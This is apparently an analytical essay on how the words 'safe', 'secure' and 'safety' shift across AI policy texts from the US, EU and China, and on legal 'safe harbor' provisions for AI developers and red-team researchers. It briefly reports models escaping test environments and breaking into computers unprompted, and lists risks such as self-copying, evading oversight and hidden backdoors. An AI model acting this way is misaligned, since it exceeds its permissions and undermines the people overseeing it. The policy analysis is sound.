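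The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which included the word "safe", and a year later signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not. The two texts differ in too many other ways to conclude that the word made the difference. The Paris signatories wrote about human rights, ethics and inequality in terms that the Trump administration disliked. The New Delhi participants mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, which requires almost nothing of a government. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, mentions criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

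It is also unclear who chose "secure". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU delegations received on February 10, more than a week before the summit, already has the same passage on secure and trusted AI as the final text. If an earlier draft said "safe", one government may have asked for the change. The Indian hosts may equally have written "secure" from the start.

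Another document from New Delhi still used the older phrase. On February 20, ministers and officials met there as the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that builds on the OECD's principles. The co-chairs' summary describes the group's mission as promoting AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" (GPAI, 2026). The co-chairs, ministers from Singapore and South Korea, did not need 87 governments to approve the summary's wording.

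Journalists and analysts also described the India summit declaration in terms of safety, which its text never mentions. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarizes a draft as a plan to ensure that AI is "safe and trustworthy", where the draft of February 10 has "secure" instead of "safe". Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* makes the same substitution in its headline. MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, reported "a global shift toward voluntary safety measures".

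### The White House Accord

Security and growth can also conflict, as the American order of June 2026 on testing advanced models shows. The order's title includes both "innovation and security". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Trump signed it less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. As a compromise, the order made the vetting voluntary.

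Models then reached beyond their test environments in a series of incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and Basu describes it as Washington's response.

Much of the press called it a safety accord, and its text does use the word "safely". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It is less clear whether the text also uses "safety". Mascellino writes that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for "AI safety", but he is paraphrasing, and the phrase may be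 his own.

The commitments are more specific than the words "safety" and "security". Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and "alignment", meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check whether the controls "are operating as intended" and report to a committee of independent board members.

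People with little else in common described the accord as being about safety. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, refers to voluntary commitments to "AI safety practices" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord*, on the conservative site Townhall, presents the accord as an achievement (Bolt, 2026). Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Only 17 months earlier, Cruz had put the word "safety" in scornful quotation marks.

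By December the White House was using the noun "safety". After officials met the companies on December 3, it announced that each would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In September the team's job had been to check that the controls worked, and officials now called that job "safety".

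Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

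The December statement counts against the claim that "security" has replaced "safety" in American policy. The administration began by dropping the word "safety" but had returned to it within two years, when models were breaking into other people's computers without anyone telling them to. "Security" alone would have been an awkward name for that problem, since no human attacker was involved.

The meaning of "safe" that returned was narrower than Biden's. The accord names areas that fit the engineering, security and catastrophic senses of the word, but it leaves out discrimination, misinformation and psychological harm. The accord's scope is close to what the Seoul ministers meant by severe risks.

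The claim about growth has held up better. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Both men could now speak well of a safety agreement because it imposed no legal duty that might slow the companies down. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial argument for it, saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

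International cooperation, Kraus's main concern, has not recovered in the same way. In 2025 he warned that governments that failed to prepare might later have to act under great time pressure and without the necessary institutions. The accord covers six American companies, and Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within days of signing it, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Domestic institutions are also weak. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, so the companies' own standards, due in January, may be the first detailed account of what "model safety" requires.

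## The case that governments never shared one meaning

The Paris statement called for AI that was both "safe" and "secure". A year later, the New Delhi declaration kept "secure" but dropped "safe". A Chinese official who read both texts in translation might have missed the change, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both ideas. According to the last of the five accounts, such mismatches have existed from the beginning because governments have always used "safe" to mean different things.

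Guo and Zhang make the most systematic case for this view in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). They collected official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They then measured which words appear near "safety" in each collection. They conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure that must stay stable.

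### How Guo and Zhang measured association

Guo and Zhang's software first joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single units, or tokens, and divided the Chinese text, which has no spaces, into words. It then moved a window 15 tokens wide along the text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They chose 15 as roughly the length of a complex clause in a policy document.

A plain count of shared windows would favor common words, since "AI" appears near almost everything. They therefore used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words share a window with how often they would do so by chance. The calculation has two steps:

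PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) ÷ (−log₂ P(x, y))

P(x) is the proportion of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the proportion that contain both words. NPMI ranges from −1, for words that never share a window, to 1, for words that only appear together. It is 0 when two words share windows as often as they would by chance.

In an invented collection of 1,000 windows, "safety" appears in 50, "robustness" in 40, and both in 20. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the windows, or two. They appear together in ten times as many, so PMI is log₂ 10, or about 3.32. Dividing by −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64, gives an NPMI of about 0.59.

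### Health, robustness and stability

The word closest to "safety" is different in each collection. The table's last two columns show how many windows contain that word and how many of those also contain "safety" or anquan.

| Texts | Uses of "safety" or anquan | Closest word | NPMI | Windows with that word | Shared windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 154 | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | 26 | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
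| China | 196 | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang infer from the word "health" that EU lawmakers think of AI safety much as they think of the safety of machinery or medical devices. Because "reliability" comes second in the American texts, Guo and Zhang read safety there as an engineering property. In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" and "rights and interests" follow "stability", and they call anquan "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order.

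The European result rests on the most data, because "health" occurs 83 times. But EU lawmakers constantly repeat the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which puts "health" next to "safety" whatever the lawmakers mean.

The American result is very weak. The window moves one token at a time, so a single mention of a word falls in 15 successive windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, so the leading American finding almost certainly comes from one mention. The same is true of "reliability". "Harm" has a lower NPMI, 0.18, but its 72 mentions make it much better evidence.

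The choice of documents also affects the results. The most frequent term in the American tables is "automated system", the preferred term in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* but not in most later documents. Different words could easily have appeared near "safety" in a collection built around NIST's framework or the 2025 AI Action Plan.

The number of windows also seems too small. Solving the formula for the total with the published counts gives about 2,000 windows for the United States and 7,400 for the EU, but the AI Act alone is far longer than 7,400 words. Guo and Zhang must have dropped most of the words before counting, so a 15-token window probably covers several sentences rather than the single clause they intended.

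Readers also cannot compare the scores between places. In the Chinese texts, every window with "rights and interests" also contains anquan, but the NPMI is only 0.225 because anquan appears in more than a third of all windows and would often occur alongside the phrase by chance. For the same reason, "stability" could have scored no higher than about 0.26.

Guo and Zhang also describe anquan as a "super-node" that ties technical terms to political ones. Their evidence is degree centrality, the share of other terms in the network that a term is linked to. Anquan has the highest value in the Chinese network, 0.286. But "safety" has the same value in the European and American networks, where it ranks lower because other terms have more links.

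A more basic limit is that these studies compare places, not years. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that they cover only 2023 to 2025 and that the pattern may shift. It had already shifted in the EU, according to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025), which used software and expert readers to identify themes in eight EU documents. Before the AI Act, the main themes were ethics, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, enforcement and compliance became more prominent. An expert group wrote the early documents and EU institutions wrote the later ones, so this shift, too, partly reflects a change of author. Still, the European meaning of AI terms was not fixed over these years.

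### Anquan and its translators

Even without Guo and Zhang's statistics, the documents themselves support much of their point about China. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from China's State Council, appeared nine months after the White House's two reports of October 2016. Near the start, the State Council promises the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", just after listing as problems changes to employment, effects on law and social theories, violations of privacy, and challenges in international relations. It also mentions economic security and social stability. The White House reports had nothing so broad under the heading of safety.

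The quotation comes from an English translation by four China specialists, who had to choose between "safe" and "secure" each time the word anquan appeared. In their version, AI development should be "safe", but applications should be "secure and controllable". Self-driving cars and service robots need "safety management laws", while the government as a whole needs a system of "AI security supervision". The translators used both words in a section on policing, counterterrorism, food inspection and earthquakes, where the government promises better "public safety and security".

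The translators' choices are sensible, but they introduce a distinction between "safe" and "secure" that the State Council did not make. Anyone who searched the translation for each word would think the distinction was in the original.

Chinese authors and their foreign translators sometimes choose different English words for *anquan*. A Chinese national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025 came with an English title containing the words "basic security requirements". CSET titled its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). According to a translator's note, the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. But CSET's full title begins "Cybersecurity Technology", so it translates *anquan* as both "security"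 and "safety" in the same title.

The standard's requirements don't fit the English words "safety" or "security" very well. A company may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. A chatbot could fail such a test by giving a calm, accurate answer to a forbidden political question, even if there had been no accident or attack.

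Chinese institutions also approach AI through cybersecurity. This standard comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the government research institute CAICT, compares AI anquan with "traditional" network anquan and data anquan. An English translation has to switch from "safety" to "security" partway through that comparison, which hides the fact that all three terms share a word.

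Many other languages have one everyday word for both safety and security, including German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*), Italian (*sicurezza*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*). This is a good reason not to read too much into the Chinese word *anquan*. Germany and Spain apply the same EU AI Act as Ireland, and the German version does not contain China's rules on political content. A government can use a single word to treat the two ideas as one, but drafters can still separate them with a definition.

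### The Chinese frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 had set out its own list of "safety risks" in September 2024. In the official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the committee puts all of the following under that heading:

- models that perform badly in complicated surroundings, or invent facts;
- biased training data and discrimination;
- theft of a model's parameters, and hidden backdoors;
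- help with making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons;
- threats to "ideological security";
- changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education;
- AI that becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.

The list covers the engineering, security, social-harm and catastrophic senses of "safe", but some items fit none of them. One is views on fertility, which are not a safety matter in any American or European text discussed so far. TC260 supplied the English version itself but didn't use one word consistently. Most headings use "safety risks", one uses "safety and security risks", and the first principle calls for "equal emphasis on development and security".

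TC260 also lists supply chains among the safety risks, warning that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, so China treats as a safety risk a policy that the United States considers protective. This is probably the best single example for the fifth account.

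A year later TC260 and China's computer emergency response center issued version 2.0. It keeps the first version's structure but adds a third class of risk for the wider effects of large-scale AI use, such as lost jobs and energy demand. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 also grades risks at five levels, from low to "extremely serious", by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it.

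Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, regard the framework's new material on catastrophe as significant. Its drafters warn that terrorists may be able to obtain knowledge of weapons through AI, and suggest "circuit breakers" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system. An appendix puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer add that control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far and will probably continue to. The framework is not binding, though Chinese officials tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly.

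Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025). In the US or British government, different officials would normally handle those three aims.

The additions also show that the meaning of anquan widened within China. Jobs got a passing mention in 2024 and a proper discussion in 2025. Because the term itself stayed the same, a search for renamed institutions or retitled policies would miss the change.

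### Two uses of "safety" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, uses "safety" in two main ways, one of which is in the term "safety component". This term helps decide whether an AI system is "high-risk" and so subject to the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. In the amended wording at artificialintelligenceact.eu, it means a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The definition uses "safety" in the engineering sense but leaves out the environment, which ISO/IEC and NIST include.

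In July 2026, EU legislators narrowed what counts as a safety function in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They explain that the old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or better performance do not count.

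An elevator might have two AI systems, one that keeps the doors from closing on passengers and another that predicts which floor will be busy at noon and sends the elevator there. Only the first has a safety function. The second would still be a safety component if a fault in it could make the elevator drop, because the second half of the definition covers components whose failure is dangerous. Without that half, a company could avoid the rules by describing a dangerous system as a convenience.

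The other use is in the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which lists safety and rights as separate things the Act protects. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk because it can affect people's rights, even though it will never injure anyone. European lawmakers give discrimination much the same legal weight as injury without calling it a safety problem. The American budget office did the same in its memo of March 2024.

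The 2026 amendment uses "safety" in two senses. It bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children, and calls the images of children a grave threat to "the safety and fundamental rights of children". "Safety" has the social-harm sense here, but a recital a few paragraphs earlier confines safety functions to health, personal safety and property.

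In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security". The third applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. These developers must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Governments had already discussed three of the four at Bletchley.

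The definition of systemic risk is wider than that list. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes systemic risk in a sample framework that a developer might adopt as large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Safety" names the whole subject in the chapter's title but is only one of five items in the definition.

Guo and Zhang describe the EU as a regulator of certifiable products, which leaves out its rules for general-purpose AI models. A developer may release such a model before anyone has built a product from it. Guo and Zhang themselves counted 216 mentions of general-purpose AI and 132 of systemic risk in the European texts.

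### Which European obligations apply now

As of early December 2026, the two European uses of "safety" with the most detailed rules are at very different stages. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- The first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2, 2025. The ban on AI for sexual images without consent or of children has applied since December 2, 2026.
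- The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later.
- The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure will apply from December 2, 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and elevators, will apply from August 2, 2028.

The AI Act's duties for safety components are not yet in force, although the idea of a safety component is decades older than the Act. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

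The code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must meet the underlying duties another way. Only a harmonized standard creates a legal presumption that a company has complied, although the Commission presents the code as comparable to one. The Commission has not yet requested a harmonized standard for general-purpose models.

### Do the shared words hide different objects?

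Guo and Zhang call the problem "structural incommensurability", meaning that the same word triggers different procedures in each place, with no rule for converting the result of one into another. When Europeans speak of AI safety, they ask whether a product meets standards for health and rights. Americans ask how likely a system is to fail, and the Chinese ask how a service will affect social stability. On this argument, more goodwill would not help much, because negotiators are not negotiating about the same thing.

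Guo and Zhang expect governments to agree on joint declarations, even though such agreement looks like evidence of a shared meaning. They accept that officials can read each other's texts and settle on common wording, but they say the failure happens afterwards. China, the United States and the EU all accepted the Bletchley Declaration, and the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The UN resolution fits Guo and Zhang's argument well, since its definition is so broad that a government could support it while thinking of chip exports or political content.

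People who hold this view have a harder time explaining the overlap in detailed documents. Biden's 2023 order described models that would make it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction. A year later, China's TC260 warned of AI that helps non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both texts also mention the automatic discovery of software flaws and attacks on a wide range of targets. The Chinese drafters had very probably read the American order. They were also writing about the same kind of AI and the same kind of person who might misuse it.

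Loss of control is a similar case. In 2024 the Seoul ministers named self-copying and the evasion of human oversight, and four months later TC260 wrote about AI that copies itself and acquires outside resources. European regulators also ask developers to assess loss of control. The lists differ on less severe risks. Brussels treats a biased hiring program as a rights problem, while Beijing treats it as a safety risk. Washington has treated it as both, but has said little about it since 2025.

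The three governments disagree mainly about how far safety extends. "Incommensurable" is too strong a word for this difference, because they have described several of the same dangers in nearly the same terms. Guo and Zhang also fail to rule out rivalry as a reason for the lack of cooperation. They argue that countries that govern different objects cannot be competing over a single asset, but two governments can regulate chatbots quite differently and still compete for the same chips.

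The fifth account is right that a count of "safe" across countries would mix several meanings, some of which exist only in translation. It does less to explain why American officials, writing in the same language throughout, added bias to AI safety and then removed it within a few years. Negotiators could apply the advice in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is to replace the word "safe" with a specific objective where possible. An agreement to test whether models help people make biological weapons could work in English and Chinese without either side having to define anquan, which can mean safety or security.

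## Safe harbor: the word used for protection from liability

A "safe harbor" is a legal rule that shields people or companies from liability or penalties if they meet stated conditions. American officials and legislators have proposed several for AI developers since 2020. The phrase adds an ambiguity in English, because "safe" here refers to the developer's legal protection.

### How a safe harbor works

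A well-known example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that protects websites hosting what their users upload. Suppose a musician finds her album on a video site, where a user posted it without permission. The site has a duty not to infringe her copyright. The act's main conditions are that the site did not know about the copy, removes it promptly once she complains, and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. If the site meets the conditions, she cannot collect damages from it. She can still sue the user, but if he is anonymous or has no money, she bears the loss.

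In this rule, "safe" means that the site is protected from the musician's legal claims, not that music, computers or children are any safer. Congress accepted that some copyright owners would not be compensated, because few companies would host uploads if a single upload could lead to a ruinous lawsuit.

Proposals for AI have the same parts: a duty, a condition, a protection, and somebody who bears the loss if harm still occurs. The protection can take several legal forms:

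- Immunity bars a claim altogether.
- An affirmative defense is an argument that the defendant must raise and prove. If it succeeds, the defendant wins even if the accusations are true.
- A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the defendant behaved properly until the other side produces evidence against it.
- A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before the government can sue.
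- A regulatory sandbox suspends a rule while a company tests a product under supervision. It holds off the regulator, but it does not necessarily stop an injured person from suing.

Lawyers call any of these protections a safe harbor when it gives a company enough certainty, so the phrase is more common in commentary than in the laws.

### Pilot programs in the 2020 memo

Vought used "safe harbor" in his 2020 memo on regulating AI, in a list of alternatives to regulation. An agency could use these alternatives if it decided that existing rules were enough or that the costs of a new rule would outweigh its benefits. It could grant waivers and exemptions, or run a pilot program with a safe harbor, and collect data on how the AI performed. Those data might inform later rules.

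Vought also required any waiver to be consistent with the memo's ten principles, one of which is safety and security. He used "safe" for what AI should be and "safe harbor" for the protection a company might get, which depended partly on its AI being safe.

The memo directed agencies to consider using powers they already had, but did not itself protect any company from liability. The agencies' plans for following it were not due until May 17, 2021, four months after Trump left office.

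### The NIST defense in Colorado and Texas

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205*, a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. The law offered accused companies an affirmative defense if they met two conditions. The company had to discover and fix the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply with both the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, or with a comparable framework.

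The defense applied only against the state attorney general. It would not have hindered a rejected job applicant who sued under an older discrimination law.

Colorado's legislators named the "latest version" of NIST's framework, which let a federal agency change the terms of a state defense. The White House has asked NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. A company accused of discrimination in Colorado could have defended itself by following a text from which NIST had cut some of the advice on discrimination.

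No company ever used the defense. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, compares the two laws and finds "fewer safe harbors" in the new one. It drops the NIST defense, along with a presumption that companies complying with the act had used reasonable care. Instead, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. But the new law also drops the duty of care, so companies need less protection from liability. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

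Texas has a similar defense in force. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a company can escape liability to the state if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's companion guide on generative AI or another recognized framework. The act also creates a sandbox in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this "an AI sandbox with limited safe harbors for testing AI" and gives January 1, 2026, as the act's effective date.

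### Two federal bills

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Senate in June 2025. Its main provision, headed "Safe Harbor Eligibility", covers errors by an AI product that a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses to serve a client.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The first, a model card, describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limits. The second, a model specification, contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those that users normally cannot see. The developer must also tell professionals about known failures. In return, it is immune from civil liability for the product's errors, including under state law, unless it acted recklessly or willfully. The immunity does not cover claims of fraud.

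Senator Lummis's bill does not extend the safe harbor to professionals who use AI. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says that doctors and others keep their legal duty to check what the AI tells them. Lummis denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and said it would "encourage safer AI development".

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in September 2025. Companies would apply to the White House science office for a temporary waiver of federal rules, and the office would forward each application to the relevant agencies within 14 days. Each agency would weigh the benefits, which could include new jobs, against the risks to health and safety or property and the risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices. It would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the science office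 would presume the agency had no objection. Waivers would last two years, and a company could keep one for up to ten, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The bill defines a "health and safety risk" as one likely to cause death, bodily harm or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health. This definition is close to the engineering sense of "safe" but narrower than the ISO/IEC definition, because the bill treats damage to property separately. Cruz distrusted "safety" as a political slogan but still used the word for physical harm.

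As of the latest reports, Congress had not passed either bill. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. AGORA's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) still described Cruz's bill as proposed in February 2026. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

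### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 originally proposed the broadest of these safe harbors, but the final law did not include one. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Senator Jerry McNerney's office described the standards as voluntary, with "certain legal protections" for developers that met them.

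The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that certification was an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defense covered anyone the injured person might sue, including a company that bought a certified product and used it carelessly. In the committee's example, a firm notices serious problems in certified driving software, puts its vehicles on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the firm or the developer.

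That April, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. By July 2026 the presumption was gone too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a bill about standards for AI auditors, with no liability protection for the companies they audit. Under the bill, however, failure to meet a published standard would not by itself create liability.

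The bill became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to take steps toward choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The official digest of the final version does not mention the presumption. CIO Dive reports that on the same day the governor signed a companion bill that creates a registry of AI auditors.

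### An overdose with and without protection

Suppose a developer sells software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The developer follows ISO/IEC 42001, holds a certificate from an approved organization, and has published everything the RISE Act would require. A doctor accepts a recommended dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, and the patient has a brain hemorrhage. The patient's care and lost wages come to $400,000. The developer's engineers had noticed the fault 20 days earlier but had put off fixing it until the next release.

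Here is what would happen if she sued for negligence under each rule:

| Rule | Her claim against the developer | Her claim against the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Following the standard is evidence of care, but a jury can still find the delay negligent | Succeeds if a careful doctor would have caught the error |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional | Fails unless the misconduct was intentional |
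| SB 813 with the presumption | Can succeed if she has evidence of the delay | Same as with no protection |
| RISE Act | Fails unless the delay was reckless | Same as with no protection |
| Colorado's 2024 defense or the Texas defense | Same as with no protection, because the defense works only against the state | Same as with no protection |

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the patient and her insurer would probably bear the whole $400,000. Under the RISE Act, she could recover only from the doctor, and if he had checked the dose with reasonable care, she would recover nothing.

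The presumption would have changed less than it seems to. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove it, so a patient with no evidence of the delay would probably lose even without the presumption. If she had the engineers' messages, she could overcome the presumption.

Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a new and material failure. If the hemorrhage had happened on day 45 and no warning had been published, the developer would have lost its immunity, provided that the missing warning caused the injury.

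The software is the same in every row of the table. If its conditions of use include patients with weak kidneys, it is unsafe under NIST's definition because it endangered a patient's health, regardless of any certificate or published document.

### Reward for care, or immunity for paperwork

Supporters of safe harbors argue that uncertainty about liability is itself harmful. The RISE Act states in its findings that this uncertainty has slowed the adoption of useful AI in medicine, law and finance. A developer that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may keep a good product off the market, or publish little about its faults for fear that lawyers will quote it. A safe harbor can give developers a reason to publish by making publication a condition of protection. Academics and other experts who supported SB 813 also argued that government agencies cannot keep up with AI, whereas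 independent specialists could revise their standards quickly and developers would have a reason to follow them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered that companies are careful because they risk having to pay for injuries. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. A company that bought the product would have a reason to avoid learning about them, since it could lose the defense only through intentional misconduct and could hardly intend a harm it didn't know about. Certifiers would compete for customers, most easily by lowering their standards. The staff also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

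The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, objected that a safe harbor matters most when the standard a company followed was not good enough. If the standard was good, courts already let the company argue that it met its duty of care by following it.

Technology companies' own associations also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. This complaint weakens the argument that a safe harbor gives companies certainty, because they would have little certainty if they could not tell whether it protected them.

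The effect of a safe harbor depends largely on how closely its condition is tied to the harm. Under the copyright law, the site has to remove the infringing file, which ends the infringement on that site. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a company organizes its work, and a well-organized company can still sell a faulty dose calculator. The RISE Act falls in between, because a published warning might lead a doctor to check a dose but does not correct the dose.

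Critics have the better argument when the condition for protection is mainly procedural, especially since neither the RISE Act nor SB 813 offered injured people another source of money. When Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from many lawsuits in 1986, it also set up a program to compensate injured people without proof of fault. A similar program for AI could compensate victims, but it would not address the complaint that liability protection weakens incentives to prevent harm. Any estimate of that effect is a guess, because neither AI bill's shield against private lawsuits has taken effect.

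### Protection for people who test AI

The term "safe harbor" can also describe a rule that exposes companies to more scrutiny. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a safe harbor for independent researchers. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to try to make it do so, and companies' terms of service often forbid this. A researcher who breaks those terms can lose their account and may also fear a lawsuit.

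Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for reporting vulnerabilities. They also asked for a technical commitment to protect such researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent reviewers approve access or giving researchers a fair way to appeal a suspension.

This safe harbor protects the researcher, and the company has to accept any embarrassment a test causes. The proposal has the same legal structure as the RISE Act but nearly the opposite effect on a developer, because outside testers may find faults that its own engineers missed or put off fixing. It relies on promises from companies, so a legislature would need to act only if they refused to make those promises or broke them.

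### A separate idiom

"Safe harbor" is a separate idiom, so its use in AI bills does not show a change in the meaning of "safe". The phrase meant the same thing in American law in 1998 as in the AI bills of 2025. It refers to protection from liability rather than to any quality of the AI, and a legislator can offer or refuse that protection whether or not the product is dangerous.

Drafters also use "safe" for protection from lawsuits and "safety" for what a product might do in the same passage. Under "Safe Harbor Eligibility", the RISE Act lets developers withhold trade secrets only if these are "unrelated to the safety" of the product. Colorado's 2024 act uses "safety" in a third sense. Its "safety clause" is standard wording that Colorado legislators use to exempt a bill from a referendum. A count of "safe" and "safety" in these texts should exclude "safe harbor" and "safety clause".

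The history of SB 813 also suggests that its drafters did not consider protection from lawsuits part of what "safe" meant. They removed that protection from the bill and continued to write about safety. The July 2026 version defined an "advanced safety standard" and proposed a commission with "Safety" in its name.

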